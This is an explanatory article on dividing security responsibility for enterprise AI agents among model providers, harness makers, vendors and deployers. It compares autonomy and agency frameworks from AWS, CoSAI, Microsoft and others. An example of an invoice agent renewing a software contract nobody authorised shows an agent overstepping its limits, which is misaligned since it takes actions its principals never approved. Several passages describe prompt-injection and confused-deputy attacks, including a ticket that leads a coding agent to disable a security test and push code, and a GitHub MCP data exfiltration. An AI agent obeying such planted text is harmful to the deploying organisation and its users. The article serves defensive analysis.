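# Who is responsible for the security of autonomous AI agents in enterprises

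## How an enterprise agent is put together, and who supplies each part

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It picks an action, carries it out through a software tool, takes in the result and picks the next one, until it reaches the goal it was given. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, process invoices and write code. These tasks require access to company data and the power to change records, often inside systems that other companies run. Most enterprises buy or rent the agent's parts from several suppliers. When an agent leaks data or damages a system, the enterprise and its suppliers have to work out who was responsible for preventing it.

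Hardly anyone in the industry claims that one party can secure an AI agent alone, but there is disagreement about how to divide the responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives roles to model developers, deployers and users. The forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026, the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid compared guidance from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, the industry's Coalition for Secure AI and the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, and found no agreement on who answers for an agent's behaviour.

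### The parts

The model in an agent only takes in text and produces text. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains it, and the enterprise accesses it directly or through a platform provider, a company that hosts models on its own cloud. Amazon is a platform provider through its Bedrock service. It added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to Bedrock in November, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

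The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and applies approval rules. A tool call is the model's request for the harness to run a function, such as a database query or a file deletion. Thoughtworks' *The harness is a product* also lists the agent's standing instructions, the state it carries between steps, and the telemetry that lets engineers reconstruct a failure as parts of the harness. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, told a Tokyo conference in September 2026 that the same model in a different harness gives completely different results on the same task, as @IT reported in *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*. Some enterprises buy a finished harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, from an agent platform provider (the harness maker, for short). Others have an in-house or outside application developer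 assemble the model, harness and tools into a working agent. Either way, the customer usually adds its own instructions and settings, and Thoughtworks observes that few companies have a named person accountable for the result.

Tools connect the harness to everything else. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting a harness (the client) to tool servers. GitHub runs an MCP server for its own product, but a third party or a developer on a laptop can also run one.

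Most of the data an agent reads belongs to the deploying organisation, the enterprise that puts the agent to work, but support tickets, emails and web pages come from outsiders. Credentials are the keys and tokens that open each system. The system's vendor issues them, and either the enterprise or a single employee gives them to the agent, sometimes with one click on "allow". The security company Nudge Security found that agents which employees build for themselves often run on the builder's own access, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026).

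OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, distinguishes two ways to host an agent. In one, the enterprise runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and manages the credentials, while the model provider only processes what the agent sends it. In the other, a provider operates the platform and the harness, and the enterprise decides who may invoke the agent and what it may reach. The two can be mixed, and the guide counts a gateway that the enterprise runs as the enterprise's own, even when an agent on someone else's servers sends the request.

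Few enterprises have only one agent. Among Nudge Security customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. These companies already pay for monitoring, so the figures may not apply to other companies.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to move a client's renewal date in a customer database that another company hosts.

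1. The harness combines the manager's sentence with the standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools.
2. It sends this bundle to the model, usually on the servers of the model provider or platform provider.
3. The model returns a short structured text with the name of a tool, the client's number and the new date. Nothing in the database has changed yet.
4. The harness compares the request with its approval rules. Depending on the settings it goes ahead, refuses, or asks the manager to confirm.
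5. The harness sends the call to the database vendor's MCP server, along with a token that, in this example, stands for the manager.
6. The vendor's system checks that the token is valid and that the manager's account may edit this record. It changes the date.
7. The result travels back to the harness, which adds it to the context, and the loop starts again.

The check at step 6 covers only the account, not whether anyone wanted this particular change. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is lapsing and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Step 7 matters because whatever the outside system returns enters the same stream of text as the manager's instruction.

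### How the cloud split works

Before agents came along, enterprises already divided security with their suppliers under the cloud shared responsibility model. The provider secures the service, and the customer secures its own configuration and data. Many early customers mistakenly believed that AWS or the software vendor was responsible for protecting the data they put in the cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026).

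How responsibility is divided between the provider and the customer depends on how much the customer rents. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents virtual machines and storage. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the virtualisation layer, and the customer patches the operating system and everything above it. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also looks after the operating system and the runtime, and the customer keeps responsibility for its own code. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer rents a finished application, such as the sales software Salesforce, and looks after only its accounts, settings and data. These remain the customer's responsibility under all three models. TecnoAndroid gives the example of a customer copying data from AWS to Salesforce. Each provider is responsible for its own infrastructure while it holds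 the data, and the customer is responsible for the copying.

A June 2017 breach shows how easily responsibility can be assigned under the model. A misconfigured storage bucket at Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records. According to Backslash Security, a security vendor, AWS's infrastructure was fine and the access controls existed, but the customer had not turned them on.

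Much of this clarity comes from the clear separation between layers. A provider can patch the software that divides one physical server into many virtual ones without knowing what its customers run there. Ordinary software also does what its developers programmed it to do, so a customer can read the settings and know roughly what they will do. The customer also chooses the actions, so when data leaves a storage bucket, either someone on the customer's side sent it or an intruder got in. The software reseller SoftwareOne (2026) puts more weight on people, saying that enterprises know which part is theirs and have built up the skills to look after it. That seems right as well, though it is easier to build up skills for a stable list of duties.

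An agent still has layers, but text from one layer can change what the others do. The agent's actions are hard to predict, and it chooses many of them itself. The number it chooses depends on its autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts without a human starting, approving or watching each step.

### Responsible, accountable, liable

Arguments about agents go wrong when people mix up the different meanings of "responsible". Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation gave the Tokyo audience an invented example, which @IT also reported. A customer's order never arrives, and a support agent refunds $4,800 instead of $48. The order record correctly lists 4,800 cents, but the model drops the unit when it calls the refund tool, and the tool treats the number as dollars. Jones asked the audience whether the team, the runtime, the model, or the tools and data were to blame. Most picked the team.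 Jones answered that the model made the mistake, but the team has to answer for the result.

The shop had told an engineer to build a cap on refunds. That engineer is *responsible*, which means having to carry out a task or run a control. The head of customer support is *accountable*, which means she answers for whether the control worked, even though she didn't build it. She has to explain to the board why no cap stopped the payment. If the error had gone the other way and the customer had received 48 cents, the customer could have sued, and the shop would be *liable*, which means it would bear the legal consequences. None of these terms applies to the model, although it caused the error.

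Real companies also divide these roles among different parties. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* cites a survey by the cloud company Fastly in which 73% of organisations said that the chief information security officer is ultimately accountable for a breach. The work of managing incidents mostly falls to others, with IT operations taking part at 69% of organisations and the cybersecurity team at 64%. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) recounts how a tribunal rejected Air Canada's 2024 argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and that the airline was not liable for the chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares.

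### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not a password or a flaw in the code. The text can be in a web page, an email or the description of a tool, and it can be hidden in characters that a person would not notice on the screen. Kasm's *Stop Writing Rules, Start Isolating Environments* explains that this works because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no reliable way to tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one. Kasm has an interest in the point because it sells isolation software, but OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, also puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

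A confused deputy is a program that a party with less authority tricks into using its authority. The attacker doesn't need to steal credentials because the program already has access. Security people applied the term to ordinary programs long before agents, and it fits agents very well because they have an employee's access and take in text from strangers.

The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A prompt injection against an agent that can only summarise web pages may produce nothing worse than a bad summary. *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives an example of the reverse, in which a ticket arrives from someone who claims to be locked out of an administrator account and asks for a reset. An intake agent copies the account number from the message and passes the task to a second agent, which can reset anyone's credentials.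 Neither agent checks whether the sender has any right to that account. The ticket contains no hidden command, so this is arguably a failure by the deputy, not a prompt injection.

Some companies keep passwords away from their agents by using a proxy, a program that attaches the credential to each outgoing request. Vinay Thakker of the firm KloudStax warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that if the proxy does this for every request, it becomes a confused deputy itself.

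### The support-ticket incident

TecnoAndroid's summary of 30 November 2026 describes a case that combines all of this. A coding agent uses an MCP server to read a support ticket that contains malicious instructions. The agent then uses the developer's token to push a change to GitHub, the code-hosting service.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug that a customer has reported. The harness calls the ticket server, which returns the text of the ticket. The text describes the bug but also contains instructions to alter the code, perhaps to install an unapproved package and disable a security test (the example OpenAI uses for the same kind of attack). The model treats these instructions as part of the task and sends the harness commands to edit the files and push the result, which the harness carries out. GitHub accepts the push because the token is valid and the account has permission.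 A protection rule on the main branch, the official copy of the code, could have stopped a direct push, but someone has to turn that rule on, and by default it does not apply to administrators.

The summary includes no victim, date or description of what the change did, so it is safest to treat the case as an illustration. TecnoAndroid insists that the case is not hypothetical and reports that, in one month, 60% of Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents in the organisations observed contacted two or more outside providers, and 47% contacted three or more. These figures show that agents routinely cross company boundaries in the way the attack requires, but they are not evidence that anyone carried it out.

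In May 2025, however, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack, in which a planted issue (a public bug report) on GitHub could lead an agent to copy the contents of private code repositories into a public one. The agent could do this because GitHub's MCP server gave it the user's own credentials, which covered both private and public repositories. PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* calls this a classic confused deputy. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The ticket case involves tampering rather than theft, but it works in much the same way.

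Leaving aside whoever wrote the ticket, the case involves six parties, and each had a different piece of it.

| Party | What it had | What it could not tell from that |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each request, ticket included, while the model processed it | Whether this company wanted this change |
| Harness maker | Through its software, the developer's request, the ticket and the push, in order | Whether the push was part of the developer's plan |
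| Operator of the ticket server | The ticket, and a valid token asking for it | What the agent did afterwards |
| GitHub | A push with a developer's valid token | That a ticket had prompted it |
| Deploying organisation | Its own policies, the access it had granted and any logs it collected | Whether the person or the agent acted, if both use one login |
| Developer | The task as they had set it | What the ticket contained, unless they read it |

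Some of these entries depend on the contract and the settings. For example, a model provider may keep no copy of the conversation if the customer has paid for zero data retention. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the older safeguards for such customers screened requests one at a time, so an attack spread over several harmless-looking requests could get past them.

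For the harness maker, the program and the company are different things. The program on the developer's machine handled every step, while the company has only the records that the program sends back. For Claude Code those records now include session transcripts, which customers can retrieve, but they leave out local configurations and any activity by other companies' models, as The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports. (Anthropic both makes Claude Code and provides its models, so the first two parties in the table may be one company.)

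Only the deploying organisation could have known both what its policies allowed and which systems the agent could reach. Its logs may still be of little help. If an agent uses an employee's login, "your logs show the employee, not the agent," Nudge Security warns in a report that Help Net Security covered. The developer knew best what the task was supposed to be. But GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) points out that coding agents can write and push changes without a person reviewing each step, and a developer who uses one that way may not learn of a change until a colleague asks about it.

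## Agency and autonomy: how agents are sorted into levels

In the support-ticket case, the developer's token determined which code the planted text could make the agent change, and the approval rules determined whether anyone saw the change before it went out. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a framework from November 2025, treats these as separate properties, calling the first agency and the second autonomy.

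*Agency* is the set of actions an agent is allowed and able to take. It covers the systems the agent can reach, the operations it can perform there and the resources it can modify. *Autonomy* covers when the agent runs, how it chooses among its available actions and whether someone has to approve them. A company limits agency with permissions, while autonomy requires oversight, such as approvals and monitoring. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. AWS gives the example of an agent that can perform many actions but needs a person's approval for each.

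AWS's definition of agency also includes how closely humans have scripted the agent's work, which sounds more like autonomy. An agent with no agency follows a fixed workflow, while one with full agency works out for itself how to reach a goal. This overlap is harmless in the definitions but causes problems when AWS sorts agents into rows.

### The four AWS scopes

AWS sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates each one with an agent that helps an employee arrange a meeting.

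In Scope 1, "no agency", the employee asks when a colleague is free. The agent searches both calendars through an MCP server, compares the open slots and replies with the best ones. It follows a fixed sequence of steps and cannot change anything, so the employee sets up the meeting by hand.

In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the agent does the same search, recommends a slot and asks whether to send the invitation. It writes to the calendars only after the employee agrees. Every consequential action needs this kind of approval, but the agent can run read-only queries and ask the employee questions without it.

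In Scope 3, "supervised agency", the employee still starts the task, but the agent books the best slot without asking. The entry appears in everyone's calendar under the employee's identity. The employee can step in midway, but the agent doesn't have to wait for them to do so.

In Scope 4, "full agency", the calendar agent acts without a human request. Another agent summarises a web conference and notes that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday. The calendar agent picks up the summary, finds a time when all six are free and books the session using the identity of the person who wanted it.

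For each scope AWS lists controls under six headings, which it calls security dimensions:

- identity, meaning who or what is acting and with which rights
- protection of data and of the agent's memory, where an attacker could plant false information that affects later sessions
- audit and logging
- controls on the agent and the model, such as isolated environments and filters on inputs and outputs
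- agency perimeters, the limits on what the agent may do
- orchestration, meaning how the agent combines tools and works with other agents

The table condenses three of the six.

| Scope | Identity | Logging | Agency limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User and service logins, with read-only permissions | Local activity logs and a record of changes | Fixed boundaries and quotas, written into the code |
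| 2 | Also a check on the identity of whoever approves | The agent's recommendations and the human decisions on them | People must approve any change to the limits, and extra access expires |
| 3 | Also a login for the agent itself, and a way for users to delegate their identity to it | Every action, with the chain of reasoning behind it | Automated checks while the agent runs, with boundaries that can move |
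| 4 | Continuous verification, and proof that the agent is what it claims to be | Continuous logging of behaviour, with automated analysis | Limits that adjust themselves to the context |

The identity column changes most at Scope 3, where a user's login is no longer enough. If nobody had to approve the push in the ticket case, the coding agent was working at Scope 3. Its identity controls were those of a lower scope, because GitHub received only the developer's token.

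The limits in Scope 4 are odd because the agent with the most freedom gets boundaries that adapt on their own. The current web page for AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* says companies should never let a Scope 4 agent operate outside its designed purpose. A later AWS post recommends a "security box", a set of fully specified controls outside the agent that nobody can bypass by manipulating the model. These positions are compatible only if the adaptive boundaries sit inside fixed limits that the agent cannot change.

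AWS expects people to have at least as much to do as the scope rises. In Scopes 1 and 2 they start tasks and approve actions, while in Scopes 3 and 4 they spend more time auditing the agent and maintaining more complex controls. AWS advises companies to start at Scope 1 or 2 and move up as they gain confidence. If the agent behaves strangely, the system should automatically require more approvals, reduce the actions available or shut the agent off.

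### Levels based on what the human does

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which ranks the risks of agents that companies build in-house, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) adapted it to agents in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026).

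*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by the role left to the user. The user can be a person or another agent, since agents often hand work to each other.

| Level | CoSAI: what the human does | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does all the work, with information from the system | (no such level) |
| 1 | Starts each single step | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
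| 2 | Approves a plan before the agent carries it out | Collaborator: shares planning and work with the agent |
| 3 | Watches the agent work within guardrails | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Handles exceptions | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Reviews the results afterwards | Observer: reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

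CoSAI's examples run from search at L0 and code completion at L1 to scheduled reports at L4 and research agents at L5. Companies have to produce more evidence as the level rises. At L2 and L3, they must test quarterly that a human can override the agent. At L4 and L5, they must test the kill switch every month or after each deployment, and CoSAI also recommends quarterly simulated attacks on L5 agents. Accountability also shifts with the level, from the user's organisation towards the application developer and the harness maker.

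Feng and colleagues explain their levels using an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

- As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
- As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the others at any time.
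- As a consultant, the user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but can no longer take over the work.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent when it needs a password or wants the report's format confirmed.
- As an observer, the user gets a finished report and has had no say in it.

Because only the user's role changes between levels, the authors argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy and that a better model doesn't automatically raise it. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a program that only calls a calculator run unsupervised all day. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) take the same view of their own four-level scale in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, noting that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model.

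Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which each agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that can manipulate a database, the agent would need a new certificate, so the outside body would have to track agency even though it measures only autonomy.

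Level numbers don't match across schemes, so a vendor who advertises a "level 4 agent" tells the customer very little without naming the scheme. For example, an agent might plan and process a batch of invoices by itself but stop for a signature before paying anyone. That agent is L4 in Feng and colleagues' five-level scheme, closest to L2 in CoSAI's, and Scope 2 in AWS's.

The schemes also disagree about the top level. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off-switch, while AWS wants people to be able to redirect a Scope 4 agent as it works. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, states that fully autonomous agents appear in the taxonomies but are not yet in operation. This may be true under a strict definition, but it is harder to believe under AWS's, which covers a fairly ordinary program that reads meeting notes and books a room.

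### How people grant autonomy in practice

Developers don't set the level alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions between people and agents from two sources. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all of them concerned software. Its public API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents, covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic could see only individual tool calls there.

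Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

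Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting make the interruptions weaker evidence of security oversight. In 32% of cases the user wanted to add missing technical context or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow hasn't necessarily checked what it was doing. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

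Claude's median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused it. Claude also limits its own autonomy to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has.

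Assigning an agent a permanent level is difficult because its settings can change. An agent that asks before every change belongs in AWS's Scope 2. If an employee turns on auto-approve, the agent moves to Scope 3, where AWS expects it to have its own login and the company to log every action. Turning on auto-approve doesn't set up either of these. CoSAI tells companies to record the level of any agent at L3 or above and review it every quarter, but an employee can change the level between reviews.

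The API data are more reassuring in some ways. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions. But humans appeared to be involved in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, where their involvement might matter most, compared with 87% on the simplest.

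Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. The sample counts tool calls rather than agents, which gives more weight to coding agents because they make many calls per task. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval for every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells an agent that can work without approvals, but Feng and colleagues also worry that bored users will approve whatever appears on the screen.

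### What a single ladder leaves out

AWS defines agency and autonomy separately but gives them the same value as each other in each scope of its matrix, so the scopes form a single scale. Both are "none" in Scope 1, "limited" in Scope 2, "high" in Scope 3 and "full" in Scope 4.

An agent that can rewrite a company's live production database but needs approval for each change has high agency and low autonomy, so it fits no row. Scope 2 covers agents that need approval, but their agency is supposed to be limited. Scope 3 covers agents with this much reach, but they act without approval. Most companies would probably choose Scope 2 because of the approvals. The database agent would then have the same controls as the one that asks before it sends a calendar invitation, even though a careless approval could destroy the company's customer records rather than waste an hour of someone's time.

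The calendar example has the same problem. The agent's task, booking meetings, is much the same in Scopes 2, 3 and 4, but in Scope 3 it no longer needs approval, and in Scope 4 it no longer needs a request. Its autonomy clearly grows, but it is hard to see why its agency should go from limited to full.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that companies should usually reduce what an agent can do as they let it work more independently. People then have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it should only be able to do what the model can handle reliably without help. One could defend AWS by saying that agency and autonomy tend to grow together, because a company that trusts an agent enough to drop the approvals will often give it more tools as well.

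Safin and Balta describe two designs that are missing from the AWS table. A "supertool" can take powerful and often irreversible actions, such as updating a record or sending a formal notice, but a person triggers each one. An "autonomous monitor" runs by itself but can only read, for example by scanning new legislation and posting summaries for staff. They consider both workable even under strict compliance rules. They are much more doubtful about agents with high agency and high autonomy, which face the most technical and legal obstacles. A company that moves up the AWS levels approaches that combination without passing through either of the two safer designs. Their argument is qualitative, but the reasoning about lost chances for correction seems right.

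An agent at the lowest level can do harm without changing anything. Suppose an agent can read personnel files, and an employee who can't read them asks what a colleague earns. If the agent answers, it has acted as a confused deputy and leaked private data. Fetching a web page also counts as reading, but the address the agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site.

Access to sensitive data doesn't move an agent into a higher scope in AWS's matrix, so an assistant that reads medical files can be in Scope 1 along with one that reads the lunch menu. AWS tells companies to give Scope 1 agents access to only the systems they need. On its current page about the matrix, it also recommends stronger protection for an agent's memory when the data is more sensitive.

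Anthropic had Claude score tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored lower for risk, at 3.6, even though it changes a running system, and higher for autonomy, at 4.8. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored only 1.1 for risk but 8.0 for autonomy. These are a model's rough comparisons, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the actions are hard to rank on a single scale.

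CoSAI's levels depend mainly on human oversight, which works better for cars than for agents. A car can do roughly the same damage at every level of automation, so it makes sense to classify cars mostly by who is driving. Agents differ greatly in how much damage they can do. CoSAI places scheduled reports at L4, while the database agent with approvals would be at L2. Under its evidence rules, the company would have to test the kill switch for the reports every month but could test the override on the database agent once a quarter. CoSAI asks companies to document which tools an agent may use, starting at the lowest levels, so the database access would be on record but wouldn't affect the agent's level.

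Feng and colleagues deliberately treat agency separately from autonomy and leave it out of their levels, so the levels don't account for possible damage either. Anyone who uses them to assess risk has to consider agency as well.

### Huang's grid

A month after AWS published its matrix, Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety working group, proposed renaming Scope 1 from "no agency" to "Read-Only Limited Agency". Huang (2025) argues in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* that a read-only agent still decides what to search for, which sources to use and how to combine the results. An attacker could use such an agent to collect personal data or map a company's systems.

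His larger change replaces the ladder with a grid of nine cells. The rows describe whether the agent can only read data (1), only write it (2) or do both (3). The columns describe its independence: it needs approval for most or all decisions (A), needs approval only for risky operations (B) or is reviewed after the fact (C).

A fraud detection agent that watches payments around the clock but can't block them is in cell 1C. Huang suggests limiting it to 100,000 queries an hour and raising an alert when it accesses more than 50,000 customer records in one session. These controls address leaks, which are easy to overlook because of the AWS label for read-only agents. An agent that manages server settings is in 2B because it can change test systems freely but needs approval to change live ones. A security agent that investigates attacks and disconnects infected machines by itself is in 3C, where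 a second agent checks its decisions before it acts.

The grid gives the fraud detection agent a separate place and lets a company add write access while keeping approvals. Huang recommends never increasing agency and autonomy at the same time, which is good advice that the AWS ladder cannot represent.

Huang uses "agency level" for what AWS calls autonomy, so a security team using both documents will have one term for two different things. His risk score is also inconsistent with his explanation. He multiplies the row by the column, which gives the fraud detection agent in 1C a score of 3 and a write-only agent with full approvals in 2A a score of 2. But he says in the text that the fraud detection agent poses the lower risk because it can't change anything. That explanation may well be right, in which case the formula needs fixing.

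The grid also fails to distinguish the database agent from a calendar agent that asks before it sends an invitation. Both read and write with approval for each change, so both belong in 3A. Huang lists the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the systems as factors to consider, but neither affects the cell or the score.

Safin and Balta come closer with their own scale for agency, which has five levels:

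1. The agent works only with text that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe local tools.
3. It can read outside sources.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or updates to official records.

They stress that human approval doesn't make an action easier to reverse. Sending a calendar invitation would be level 4, since the employee can cancel it, and overwriting a production database would be level 5. But on this scale, reading confidential files ranks below writing a draft, even though nobody can take back a leak. A company that uses either scheme should record the sensitivity of the data alongside the agent's level, because the level doesn't reflect it.

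### Controls without owners

A company that classifies its agent correctly still has to find out who will supply the controls. At Scope 3, for example, AWS requires the agent to have its own login. The harness maker, the platform provider or the company's own identity team could issue it, and the vendor of each connected system has to accept it. Logging the agent's reasoning also involves several parties, since the model produces the reasoning, the harness has to capture it and the company needs to be able to read it.

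AWS tells companies to determine the scope of each agent and look for gaps in the six dimensions. Its matrix shows which controls an agent needs, but AWS doesn't assign responsibility for missing controls to anyone, including itself. In May 2026, CoSAI noted that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI.

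## What vendors say is theirs and what they leave to the customer

Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic each secure the parts of an agent that they run, and leave the customer to decide what the agent is allowed to access. They are much less clear about who is responsible when an agent stays within its permissions and still does damage.

### Microsoft's matrix

Microsoft adapted the cloud split of security duties to AI by dividing an AI system into three layers. The platform layer is the model and the infrastructure under it. The application layer is the software that uses the model, which for an agent includes the harness and its plugins. The usage layer covers who uses the system, with which data and under which rules. Microsoft generally assigns a security duty to whoever performs the task, though a provider may let the customer configure some controls.

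*Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365* (Ke and Jahnke, 2026), a talk by two Microsoft employees, lists what belongs in each layer. Based on Microsoft's written guidance, the table also shows who does the work when a customer brings its own model to Azure (IaaS), builds on Microsoft's AI services (PaaS) or buys a finished product such as Copilot (SaaS).

| Layer | Contents | Own model (IaaS) | Azure AI (PaaS) | Copilot (SaaS) |
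|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | User training, identity and access, data security and governance | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Application | Plugins, design, infrastructure, safety systems | Customer | Mostly the customer | Microsoft |
| Platform | Model safety, accountability, tuning, design, training data governance | Customer, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Microsoft runs it; both share model design and tuning | Microsoft |

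Microsoft wrote this matrix for AI applications in general and has a companion document for autonomous agents, the AI agent shared responsibility model. Agents run on the same three kinds of service, so the general matrix still matters to anyone who buys an agent.

The usage row matters most for agents because it covers their access to systems and data, and the customer is responsible for it in every column. Microsoft recommends that companies start with SaaS products like Copilot, which require the least expertise and leave them with the least responsibility. Microsoft benefits from this advice because it sells Copilot, but a finished product does save the customer a lot of development work. The customer still has to decide which mailboxes and databases the agent may open, and that choice largely determines how much harm the agent can do.

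Responsibility for plugins is harder to assign. For Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application stack, including "plugin governance". But it also tells customers, in the training module *Describe the shared responsibility model*, that they are responsible for restricting which external connectors are available. These statements can both be true if Microsoft is responsible for how plugins run and the customer is responsible for the decision to enable one. The division is less clear if a company enables a connector to its sales database and the connector gives the agent more records than its description suggests. The company could then blame Microsoft's plugin governance, while Microsoft could point to the company's decision to enable the connector.

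Microsoft says that an AI platform needs a safety system to filter harmful inputs, and that its own PaaS and SaaS products have one built in. Yet it also makes customers accountable for mitigating prompt injection, which the training module suggests doing with input validation, access controls and monitoring. A company that writes its own application can do all three. A Copilot customer can restrict access and watch for odd behaviour, but it can validate inputs only where Microsoft provides a way. Microsoft also sells protection against these attacks. Ke and Jahnke present Microsoft Defender's real-time protection for agents as part of Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents.

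Microsoft puts more weight on usage because people who type into an AI system influence its output far more than users of ordinary software do. That makes sense for a chatbot, where the customer can train its staff and discipline anyone who misuses the system. In the support-ticket case, however, a stranger influenced the agent without ever having agreed to the company's acceptable use policy.

### Controls from the vendor, rules from the customer

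In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the industry how to secure agents. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's answer. AWS assigns nearly all the duties to "organizations", meaning whoever builds or deploys the agent. They have to secure its software and tools, grant it as few privileges as possible and keep evaluating its behaviour. AWS does not say who is responsible for the agent's actions if an organisation does all this and something still goes wrong.

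AWS supplies many of the controls. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents, runs them in small isolated virtual machines and gives them their own identities. It keeps a record that links each action to the user who invoked the agent, and it sends tool calls through a gateway that can check individual values in a call.

On AgentCore, the gateway could read the amount and block a refund like the one the shop's agent issued for $4,800 instead of $48, but only if someone at the shop had written a rule that caps refunds. Staff can draft such a rule in plain English and then review the formal version. Without one, the gateway would let the payment through, and AWS's service would have worked as designed. This resembles the open storage bucket of 2017, where the customer had a working control and hadn't turned it on. In the refund case, though, the model also chose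 the wrong amount, and a storage bucket makes no such decisions.

AWS also leaves the organisation to decide when an agent may act alone. The shop would start by having a person approve refunds, and would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the person and the agent consistently agreed, the shop could let the agent issue small refunds and review them later, while a person still approved large ones. AWS recommends making this decision separately for each type of operation, since good results with refunds are little evidence that the agent can close accounts.

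Microsoft divides responsibility for Agent 365 in a similar way. Administrators can use the product to set up guardrails for identity, policy and monitoring, but Microsoft says the product "doesn't enforce runtime behavior". If an agent doesn't support the required controls, the IT department can disable it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) advises giving every agent a named owner, which puts someone at the customer's organization in charge of these decisions.

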